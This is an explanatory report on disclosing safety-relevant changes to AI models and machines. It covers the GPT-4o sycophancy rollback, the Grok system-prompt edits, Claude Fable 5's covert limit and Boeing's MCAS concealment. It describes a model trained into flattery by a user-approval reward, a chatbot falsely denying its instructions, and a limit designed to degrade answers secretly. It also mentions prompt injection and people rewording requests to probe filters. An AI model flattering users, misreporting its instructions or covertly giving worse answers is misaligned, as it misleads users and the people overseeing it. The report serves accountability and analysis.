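# Disclosure of safety-relevant modifications to AI systems and robots

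## What is a safety-relevant modification, and who could be told about it?

A safety-relevant modification is a change to a system's behaviour, limits, design or governing rules that could raise or lower the chance or severity of harm. The term covers changes to AI models, such as chatbots and coding agents, and to physical machines, such as industrial robots, cars and medical devices. Makers can keep changing these products after people have begun to rely on them. A carmaker can send new software to a vehicle overnight. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can swap it for another mid-conversation, and the user may have no way of noticing.

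An undisclosed change is a modification that takes effect without anyone telling the people who rely on the system or oversee it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses a related term, "silent update", for a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. That term is wider because it includes changes with no bearing on safety, but narrower because it excludes machines and changes to a company's internal rules that no user would see.

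The words "could alter" set a low threshold, which is necessary because a maker often cannot tell when making a change whether it will affect safety. Laws that attach duties to changes generally set a higher threshold, often called "substantial modification", which each law defines differently or leaves undefined.

### Where makers can change a system

After releasing a model, an AI developer can train it further or compress it, for example by quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision so that it costs less to run. Abraham and Bucknall place these changes in the model layer. Their system layer consists of the parts around the model, such as filters and tool access. Their surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the same model. They observe that current rules apply mainly to the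 model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer.

The quickest of those system-layer changes is editing the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. This doesn't require training the model, and one new sentence can permit or prohibit discussion of a subject.

A filter, or classifier, is an automated check that looks for risky content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company runs such checks on every request to its models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. A request that looks like offensive hacking goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning is blocked. Sending a flagged request to a different, usually weaker,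 model is called a fallback. OpenAI has also used fallbacks, and its *Cyber Safety* names GPT-5.2 as the model that receives suspicious security requests. A developer who makes a filter more or less sensitive changes what people can get from the product without changing the model.

Tool permissions matter most for agents, models that act through other software instead of only answering. OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, that users decide which websites the agent may reach for each project and can write their own lists of allowed or forbidden sites. It also warns that internet access brings risks such as leaked passwords and prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a web page steer the agent. Allowing more sites by default would therefore be a safety-relevant modification.

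A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards (measures that limit what a system does). At best, it is accurate for the system that the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine AI providers and found that only Anthropic identified the tested version by a fixed name that outsiders could also use to access it through the API, and they gave Anthropic only partial credit. For the other eight, readers cannot match the safety results to the version now in service.

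The last place to make a change is outside the product, in the company's safety framework, which is its published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Rewriting the framework changes which models the company will release next and with what protection. A definition limited to behaviour would miss this change because no running model behaves differently that day.

Makers can modify machines in many places too. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, says an industrial robot system includes the arm and the tool fixed to it, the control programs, the power sources, the sensors and the interfaces that monitor the work. A maker can alter any of these. Cars can also monitor the driver, for example with a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road, and a carmaker can make that check stricter or laxer in software.

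Force and speed limits are the safeguards closest to the human body. Tonola, Faroni and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications*, describe two methods from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that work beside people. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be far enough away to stop before it reaches a person. Under power and force limiting, contact is acceptable so long as it is gentle enough, which caps the robot's speed at

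v = (F / √k) × √(1/M + 1/m)

where F is the largest acceptable force on a given part of the body, k is the stiffness of that part, and M and m are the effective masses of the robot and of the body part. The heavier the robot, the lower the cap.

Many of these machines receive new software through over-the-air updates, which are sent remotely. Such an update can also be a recall, a formal and publicly recorded correction of a safety defect. For example, NHTSA (2022), the US road-safety regulator, acknowledged a recall in which Tesla's entire remedy was an over-the-air update that disabled a "rolling stop" function. The function let cars pass stop signs without halting, which makes a crash more likely.

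### Loosening, tightening and accident

Some modifications loosen a limit, such as by raising a maximum speed, making a filter less sensitive, or permitting more websites. These changes expose someone to more risk, which is a clear reason to tell people about them.

Other modifications change a safety limit unintentionally. Under the formula above, a factory that fits a heavier gripper to its robot without changing the speed setting may now exceed the permitted force on contact. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. That paper's reasoning implies that an update meant only to improve the gait could also change how far away people need to stand. Quantization, which lowers the numerical precision of an AI model, carries a comparable risk because precision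 can affect behaviour. An engineer who lowers it to save money may not think of this as a safety decision. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Together AI, that published the precision at which it served a given model, and six that did not. Accidental changes are hard for any disclosure rule to cover, because a maker can only disclose what it has noticed.

Tightening a model's limits can draw objections, as Anthropic found in June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the new model's 319-page system card contained a paragraph on requests connected with building frontier AI systems. The model was designed to give worse answers to these requests without telling the user. For cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, users saw a notice when a weaker model took over. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect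 about 0.03% of traffic. Within a day of release, after protests from researchers, including some who usually side with the company, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, according to the company statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

The Fable 5 limit came with the model rather than in a later update, but it risked the same harm as an unannounced tightening. Someone who is refused can go elsewhere, but someone who mistakes a weakened answer for the model's best may build on it, and a safety researcher could draw a false conclusion about what the model can do. Tightening also affects legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection systems can mistake ordinary security work for an attack. A robot that stops more often after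 a tightening can hold up a production line, and workers under pressure may look for a way to bypass the sensor.

### Who could hear of a change, and when

The possible recipients differ in what they can do with the information. Users can change their behavior or stop using the product. Businesses that build on the system can retest their products and warn their customers. Regulators can demand evidence or forbid the change. People the system has injured, who may never have chosen to use it, need to know what state it was in when it injured them. The public, including researchers, journalists and rival makers, can compare how companies behave.

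A disclosure to one of these groups may not reach the others. In Anthropic's own apps, a user whose request falls back from Opus 5 to another model sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. A business using the API has to set up automatic fallback itself. Until it does, it receives a technically successful response with a code giving the reason the model stopped. The business decides what its customers see. Anthropic disclosed the hidden limit on Fable 5 to the public on the day of release, in a 319-page document, but concealed it from the users whose answers it weakened.

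Timing varies just as much. A maker might need approval beforehand, give advance notice, announce the change on release, or report it afterwards. Approval gives the recipient the most power but takes the longest, which is a drawback when the modification is an urgent repair. Advance notice gives the recipient time to prepare but no power to block the change. Software companies usually announce changes on release, in notes that tend to contain little about safety. Eight of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined kept public notes, but only two flagged the safety-relevant changes in them. A business may miss even good notes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in its API through ten documented releases over nineteen months, so a company whose software called that name received a series of different models without changing its own code.

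When a repair is delivered as a software update, it is often reported only after it has been released. In a recall over slow rear-view camera images, NHTSA (2026) recorded that Tesla had already released the update, while letters to owners were due to go out on July 3.

### A faster warehouse robot

Suppose that a maker sends an update to its warehouse robots which raises their permitted speed near people from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second. The robots carry scanners that order a stop when someone comes too close. How close is too close follows from the stopping distance. Rearranging the speed limit that Tonola and colleagues give for separation monitoring yields the smallest safe distance:

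S = (h + v) × T + h × v/a + v²/(2a) + C

Here h is the speed of the person walking towards the robot, v the speed of the robot, T its reaction time, a its braking rate, and C an allowance for errors in sensing. The sum includes the person's speed because the person and the robot are moving towards each other. Robot-safety calculations commonly assume that the person walks at 1.6 metres per second. Autonomous mobile robots fall under a different standard, the one for driverless industrial trucks (ISO, 2023), but the physics of stopping is the same.

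If the robot reacts in half a second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a sensing allowance of 0.2 metres, it needs a detection distance of 2.55 metres at the old speed and about 3.5 metres at the new one. If the warehouse company leaves the scanners set to 2.55 metres, the robot will still be moving at roughly 0.9 metres per second when it hits a person walking straight at it.

The update might also include software that reacts faster. If the reaction time fell to 0.19 seconds, the old distance of 2.55 metres would still be enough at the new speed, and the maker could fairly deny that it had loosened anything. A worker watching the robot go by cannot tell whether it reacts faster. The table shows what disclosure could offer each recipient at each moment.

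| Recipient | Approval beforehand | Advance notice | Notice on release | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on the floor (users) | A say through a safety committee | Training on the new stopping distance | A message on the robot's display | An explanation of why the robots have sped up |
| The warehouse company (building on the system) | A right to refuse the update | Time to reset scanners and repeat the risk assessment | A release note giving the new speed | News that its risk assessment is out of date |
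| The workplace-safety regulator | A decision on the new speed | A chance to ask for test data | An entry on file | Grounds for an inspection |
| A visitor whom a robot hits | None: nobody knows yet who it will be | None, for the same reason | At most a sign at the door | The software version and speed at the time |
| The public, including other warehouses | A consultation | A published plan | A public change log | A published account |

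For this change, advance notice to the warehouse company would probably help most, since only that company can reset the scanners before the faster robots start work. A public change log alone would not protect anyone on the floor that morning, but it would help another warehouse with the same robots and, later, the injured visitor, who will need a dated record of the change.

### Modifications and incidents

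Disclosing a modification means telling people about a decision. The maker usually knows about it first, can date it, and could announce it before it takes effect. The notice has to explain what the system will do differently. An incident is an event, such as a collision, a leak of dangerous instructions, or a near miss that could have caused serious harm. Nobody can announce an incident in advance, and the maker may be the last to find out, so an incident report has to establish what happened and to whom.

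In practice, an accident tends to lead to the disclosure of a modification. If a warehouse robot strikes a visitor, investigators will want to know how fast it was moving and how long it had been running at that speed, and they may discover an update that nobody had mentioned. The maker will then probably lower the speed again, which is another modification. The warehouse company needs to be told about that one too, if only because its deliveries will slow down.

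A repair can also reveal a defect that the maker has not admitted. In 2021 Tesla updated Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, to recognise parked emergency vehicles better, but filed no recall. US investigators asked why, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) maintained that a manufacturer must file a recall notice whenever an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. On that view, the manufacturer must disclose the danger that prompted the update rather than treat it as routine maintenance.

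Isaac Asimov worked through much of this in "Little Lost Robot", a 1947 story later collected in *I, Robot*. Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. At a secret research base, robots keep rushing to pull technicians out of weak radiation that poses little danger, and some destroy themselves in the attempt. The government has the manufacturer build a few robots with only the first half of the law. It keeps them secret because its sole defence against opponents of robots has been that the First Law is unbreakable. The manufacturer leaves serial numbers off the whole model line, mixes the altered robots in with normal ones, and does not tell even its own chief psychologist, Susan Calvin. She learns of the change only after an irritated physicist tells an altered robot to lose itself and it hides among sixty-two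 identical normal ones. Calvin immediately sees a danger the engineers have missed. Such a robot could drop a weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then let it fall. She finds the robot, which tries to attack her, and the general in charge agrees to destroy the other altered ones. The sixty-two normal robots leave on their cargo ship, with an official cover story to explain the delay.

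## Which AI models have been changed without notice, and how did it come out?

Since the start of 2025, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each had to explain chatbot behaviour that users had little or no warning of. OpenAI had retrained a model, someone at xAI had edited a system prompt, and Anthropic had released a model with a hidden limit. Users quickly noticed the problems at OpenAI and xAI because the chatbots behaved so oddly. Anthropic designed its limit so that users would not notice it, and people learned of it only because the company had also documented it.

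### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and over the following year made five major updates aimed at its personality and helpfulness, but told users little about them. In August 2024, the company announced that a new version had been running since the previous week. In release notes quoted by Digital Trends (2024), OpenAI said it would have liked to describe exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still "an ongoing area of research". Willison found that the release notes for an apparently significant update in March 2025 consisted of a single tweet.

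The update that caused the trouble finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how it happened. OpenAI refines a model by training it on examples of ideal responses and then using reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. In April OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.

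Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the user ratings make up a share w of the total, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w. The frank answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.375. An engineer who raised w from 0.3 to 0.4 might consider the change minor, but training would now push the model towards flattery.

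OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new version before release, and a few reported that this one felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. But the A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault, because it relied heavily on users' approval, and the new signal had just trained the model to win approval. OpenAI released the version because of these results, despite the staff's doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

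Ordinary use revealed the fault. The new version praised people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI acknowledged could endanger mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, publicly conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattery). By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

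According to The Decoder, OpenAI mentioned that the update brought better handling of memories, stronger science and mathematics, and conversations that led more actively to productive results, though it published no official changelog. The company gave users no hint that the model would agree with them more, and had not recognised this itself.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, criticised that post as thin. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. In a commentary with the same title, Willison (2025) welcomed the detail and compared the account to a good engineering report on a service failure. OpenAI admitted in it that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the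 effect to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little. It promised to announce updates to the models in ChatGPT whether "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. The commitment is weaker later in the post, where OpenAI says it will "try to communicate" subtle changes if they can meaningfully alter how people use ChatGPT. It also promised to block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the measurements looked good.

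OpenAI has since announced some small changes. On 22 January 2026 it added a release note about a system prompt edit meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant, a later ChatGPT model, more conversational. On 10 February it listed another update to the same model, this time for a more measured tone. OpenAI has therefore at least partly kept its promise to announce subtle updates, although nobody outside the company can tell which updates are missing from the list. It has done less well at disclosing limitations. The January entry describes the intended improvement and mentions the personality settings, but lists no drawbacks. A similar note would not have helped anyone in April 2025, because the harm came from a side effect of the update and not from the intended improvement.

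### Grok, February to July 2025

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, an edit to its system prompt made it disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said at the time that an employee had made the edit without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a since-deleted post on the social network X, Babuschkin also wrote that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

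At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the prompt again, this time directing the version of Grok that replies on X to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about a baseball player's salary or how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. xAI said the editor had circumvented its review process, which would mean that the company's management did not know why Grok was doing this, though the editor presumably did.

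Users exposed the edit by posting the strange replies, and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced them. When CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote the claim, it answered no. A model's description of its own instructions is therefore poor evidence of what they are.

xAI put out a statement within about two days. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies and core values, and it made several promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and keep a record of each revision, so that the public could comment on every alteration. Staff would no longer be able to edit the prompt without a review, and a team would watch Grok's answers around the clock. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI had not explained how an unauthorised person came to have such extensive access, or why nobody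 had noticed at first. Nor did the company disclose what happened to whoever was responsible, Engadget added. The prompts that xAI then published consisted mostly of technical instructions, and heise found no sign of political influence in them. By then xAI had fixed the problem, so the published text could not settle what had happened on 14 May.

In July Grok started producing antisemitic remarks. xAI published a retrospective that quoted the instructions it blamed, including a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this statement did not appear in the prompt history on GitHub. xAI was copying its prompts there by hand, which he judged inadequate. He recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt was deployed.

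About two months after promising to publish its prompts, xAI was running one that was missing from its public record. The omission may have been an oversight, as Willison's remarks about the manual process suggest. But an incomplete record can mislead people more than no record, because anyone who checked GitHub would have had reason to think the line did not exist. In the same post, Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, available only on a $300-a-month plan, refused to reveal its prompt. He then added two corrections, saying that the refusal might have been a display fault and that a prompt another user had extracted from Heavy might have belonged to ordinary Grok 4. He concluded that it was impossible to be sure without more information about how Heavy works.

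xAI's explanation for both February and May was that an employee had acted alone. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, a promise to announce changes in advance would not have helped, since the people making the edits had asked nobody. An automatic public log would have recorded the edits whoever made them. It would not have prevented the May replies, but users could have found the cause that morning without waiting for xAI's statement.

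### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic planned the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 and described it in writing on the day of release, 9 June 2026. The original paragraph of the system card survives in Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, for example with the design of specialised chips or with the infrastructure for training one model across many machines. When Anthropic's system detected such a request, it would make the answer less useful by methods such as these:

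- Prompt modification, which changes the text that reaches the model.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights, often additional ones, to change the model's behaviour.
- Steering vectors, which change the model's internal state while it works. If that state at some layer is a list of numbers h, the system replaces it with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with a certain behaviour and α sets how hard to push.

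With any of these methods Fable 5 still writes the answer itself, so a label showing which model replied would reveal nothing.

Anthropic expected the limit to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, which was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For a laboratory that mainly builds training systems, the affected share of its traffic would have been far higher.

The launch announcement did not mention the safeguard on frontier development. Anthropic said in the post that it would discuss each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn, and then covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). The post said that requests in these areas would fall back to the older Opus 4.8 and that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs." Within hours of the release, people reading the system card found the paragraph on the frontier development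 safeguard, and Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

Some of the press coverage then confused the hidden limit with the open fallbacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described Fable 5 as silently defaulting to a less capable model when someone used it to build AI. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said requests were quietly rerouted to a lesser model, and Futurism gave a similar account. But Anthropic had originally specified that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model for these requests. The switch to Opus 4.8 was part of the safeguards on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and Anthropic had promised from the start to tell users about it. Anthropic's early data showed those safeguards triggering in less than 5% of sessions. That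 figure is not directly comparable with the 0.03% of traffic, because a session can contain many requests.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the limit. In the system card, it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, and noted that its terms already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that national security was another reason, as the company did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips.

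Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the limit, in a post that Willison reproduced. If a safeguard is visible, people can reword a blocked request until the notice disappears, which shows them where the boundary lies. To withstand this, a developer has to set the boundary well outside the dangerous requests, which takes time and blocks more innocent ones. A hidden safeguard doesn't give people that signal, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests wrongly flagged).

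The critics objected to the secrecy and to the limit itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, focused on the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to filter requests about biology and hacking, since it told users when it did so. But he couldn't accept a model that became less intelligent without notice, and he asked why Anthropic had not built a visible filter for AI research too. He also warned that a developer could use the same technique to manipulate a workplace whenever the model classified the work there as unsafe, though he didn't claim that Anthropic had done this.

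Other critics thought Anthropic was protecting its own lead. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies cite safety to justify monopolistic behaviour, Goldman reported.

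Anthropic addressed the objection to secrecy but kept the limit itself, which Willison would have preferred it to drop. When the company apologised on 10 June for making "the wrong tradeoff", it promised the visible fallback to Opus 4.8, and a stated reason for businesses using the API. Its spokesperson warned that with this visible approach users might see more false positives while it refined the filters, as Anthropic's own reasoning had implied. Lambert gave the company credit for moving quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust. Earlier in the year, developers had also complained that Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

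The following day Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026), which now describes the visible version. A changelog at the front records that an earlier edition described different safeguards. Anthropic removed the old description from its main place in the document and kept only some references to it in a section on the model's welfare. Readers have to look for the original wording on third-party websites.

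It is hard to judge whether Anthropic has kept its promise, partly because users had almost no time to test it. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The model returned with a stricter cybersecurity filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the change, promised users a notice whenever the filter blocked a request, and admitted that the filter would flag more harmless coding work. Anthropic also announced when it loosened a safeguard in August. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in testing. This is a good record of disclosure for the safeguards that were visible from the beginning. For requests about frontier development, the public has only Anthropic's word and the revised system card to go on, and a user who gets a weak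 answer without a notice still can't tell whether the model could have given a better one.

### Notice in a document and notice in use

A developer can disclose a safeguard in a document, such as a system card, release notes or a public history of prompts. It can also tell the person affected when the safeguard takes effect. Anthropic disclosed its hidden limit in a document but didn't tell users when the limit affected them, which is why it could be accused of secrecy over something it had published.

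Notice in a document lets people who never meet the safeguard discuss it. The protest over Fable 5 came from readers, and if Anthropic had left out that one paragraph, the hidden limit might have stayed in place for a long time. But a document cannot tell a user whether a particular answer is affected. Suppose that Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 10% of difficult requests for ordinary reasons, and that the hidden limit always makes an answer poor. If the limit acts on a share s of someone's requests, the probability that it caused any given poor answer is

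P = s / (s + 0.1 × (1 − s))

For an average user, with s at 0.03%, P is about 0.3%, low enough to reasonably ignore the limit. For a team with s at 30%, P is about 81%, so the team would have good reason to distrust every poor answer, including the roughly one in five that the limit did not cause.

Notice during use removes that doubt, because the user knows which answers to disregard. But it also helps people who are probing the boundary, and each notice covers only one request, so no user could have worked out the 0.03% figure from the notices they saw.

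It also suits some changes better than others. A fallback affects one request at a time, so a notice can accompany it. The GPT-4o update affected every conversation in ChatGPT, and users would soon have stopped noticing a warning on every answer. The nearest practical equivalent would have been a single message in the chat window on 25 April saying that the model's personality had changed. OpenAI could have written that without knowing about the flattery, and it would have given a user whose business plan suddenly received lavish praise a reason to get a second opinion.

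## What have makers of aircraft, cars and robots withheld about safety?

When a machine injures someone, prosecutors and safety agencies can demand documents, so more is known about what its maker withheld than about changes to chatbots, which outsiders often have to guess at. Boeing and the robotaxi company Cruise both admitted in writing to misleading federal officials. The evidence about Tesla and the surgical-robot maker Intuitive Surgical comes mainly from regulators' letters and recalls. The claims against Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, are one former employee's allegations.

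### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, to compete with a fuel-efficient new Airbus airliner. The MAX's larger engines and their position under the wings made the nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed corkscrew turn. Passenger flights would not normally include this manoeuvre, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, could have refused to certify an aircraft that handled badly in it. Boeing therefore added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

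The best record of what happened next is the Department of Justice's January 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, which includes a statement of facts that the company accepted as true. At first MCAS could activate only in that one manoeuvre, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound). Boeing later extended the range down to Mach 0.2, which covered almost the aircraft's whole speed range, including speeds around take-off and landing.

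Boeing also let MCAS move the tail further, by up to 2.5 degrees per activation instead of 0.6. The two changes are connected, because the force on a tail surface depends roughly on its angle and on the square of the airspeed:

force ∝ angle × speed²

In air of the same density, the surface has to move four times as far at half the speed to give the same push, and 2.5 is a little more than four times 0.6. The larger movement was therefore reasonable for a slow aircraft whose nose was too high. But if the software activated when the nose was not too high, it would now push the aircraft down hard, possibly close to the ground.

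MCAS could easily activate in error because it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. In its review of the MAX, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of the tail movement as separate safety issues.

#### What the FAA and the pilots knew

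Two groups within the FAA assess a new airliner. One decides whether it is airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much extra training pilots need if they already fly the previous version. Boeing briefed the evaluation group on MCAS in June 2015, when the software still operated only in the high-speed turn. After widening the software's range, Boeing told FAA airworthiness staff but not the evaluation group.

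Even on the airworthiness side, some people apparently did not know about the change. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020) reconstructed the history of the certification. Courthouse News reported that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew of the change, but certification engineers told the investigators that they did not. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), the inspector general also faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the modifications, which included much greater power to lower the nose. These findings are compatible with the 2021 statement of facts if Boeing told the flight-test staff but the information did not reach the certification engineers.

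The evaluation group's decision mattered commercially because simulator training is expensive. A pilot can complete "Level B" training in a few hours on a tablet, anywhere in the world. "Level D" generally requires a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and pilots can't fly paying passengers while they are in it. One of Boeing's design objectives was that the MAX should need no more than Level B. In December 2014 its chief technical pilot for the MAX, whose team supplied information to the evaluation group, wrote that he would get the blame if Boeing lost Level B and "tens of millions of dollars" with it. Boeing later estimated the cost of simulator training at $243.6 million.

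On 16 August 2016 the evaluation group provisionally approved Level B, unaware that MCAS had changed. Boeing's chief technical pilot found out three months later, when the software activated at low speed while he was flying a simulator. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told the two of them. Until then the failure had been internal to Boeing, whose engineers had changed the system without informing the staff who dealt with the evaluation group.

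Boeing admitted that the concealment after the simulator flight was deliberate. Soon after the flight, an FAA employee asked the chief technical pilot about it, and he did not mention what he had learned. Within a week of receiving a draft of the FAA's training report, he asked the FAA to remove a reference to MCAS, saying the software operated only outside normal flight. He repeated the request in January 2017. The report the FAA published that July specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS, so the manuals and training materials for US airlines omitted it too.

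These admissions bind only the company. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud, after his lawyers argued he was a scapegoat.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found further omissions in Boeing and FAA records. The MAX was supposed to have an alert that warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing knew the alert didn't work on most of the fleet but kept delivering the aircraft. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing had no duty to share this finding with the FAA or its customers, and the staff thought this was a strong argument for creating one. Later in 2020, Congress passed a law with new disclosure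 duties.

#### Two crashes

The first 737 MAX to crash, operated by Lion Air, had nearly crashed the day before. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted it with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention that the crew had used the switches.

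The crew who flew the aircraft the next morning therefore did not know what had saved it on the previous flight. MCAS activated more than 20 times before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

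The Fifth Circuit, ruling on the later criminal case in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. The House staff gave a broader explanation that included Boeing's secrecy, faulty engineering assumptions and weak FAA oversight. The second crash supports the broader explanation. Boeing had already told airlines about MCAS, and in November 2018 Boeing and the FAA had sent them instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser, yet the Ethiopian crew still lost control. Earlier disclosure would have given the Lion Air pilots a much better chance and might have led the FAA to question the design, but disclosure alone would not have fixed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

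Boeing's disclosures remained unreliable after the first crash. The chief technical pilot had left in July 2018, and the colleague who succeeded him told the FAA that he had not previously known about the wider range of MCAS, although he had discussed it in the November 2016 chat.

#### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer prosecution for three years. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.51 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines for losses during the grounding, $500 million to the victims' families, and a criminal fine of $243.6 million. The fine equaled Boeing's estimate of what simulator training would cost, and was the lowest amount in the range under the sentencing guidelines.

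Prosecutors decided against appointing an independent monitor, partly because they concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. They also noted that other Boeing employees had disclosed the change to a different part of the FAA. But they gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure. They gave it only partial credit for cooperation because it had frustrated the first six months of their investigation.

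In May 2024 prosecutors determined that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the two sides made a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements, and the government would ask the court to drop the charge.

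O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed for passenger safety, FlightGlobal reported. He concluded that the law did not let him refuse merely because he disagreed about the public interest. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing.

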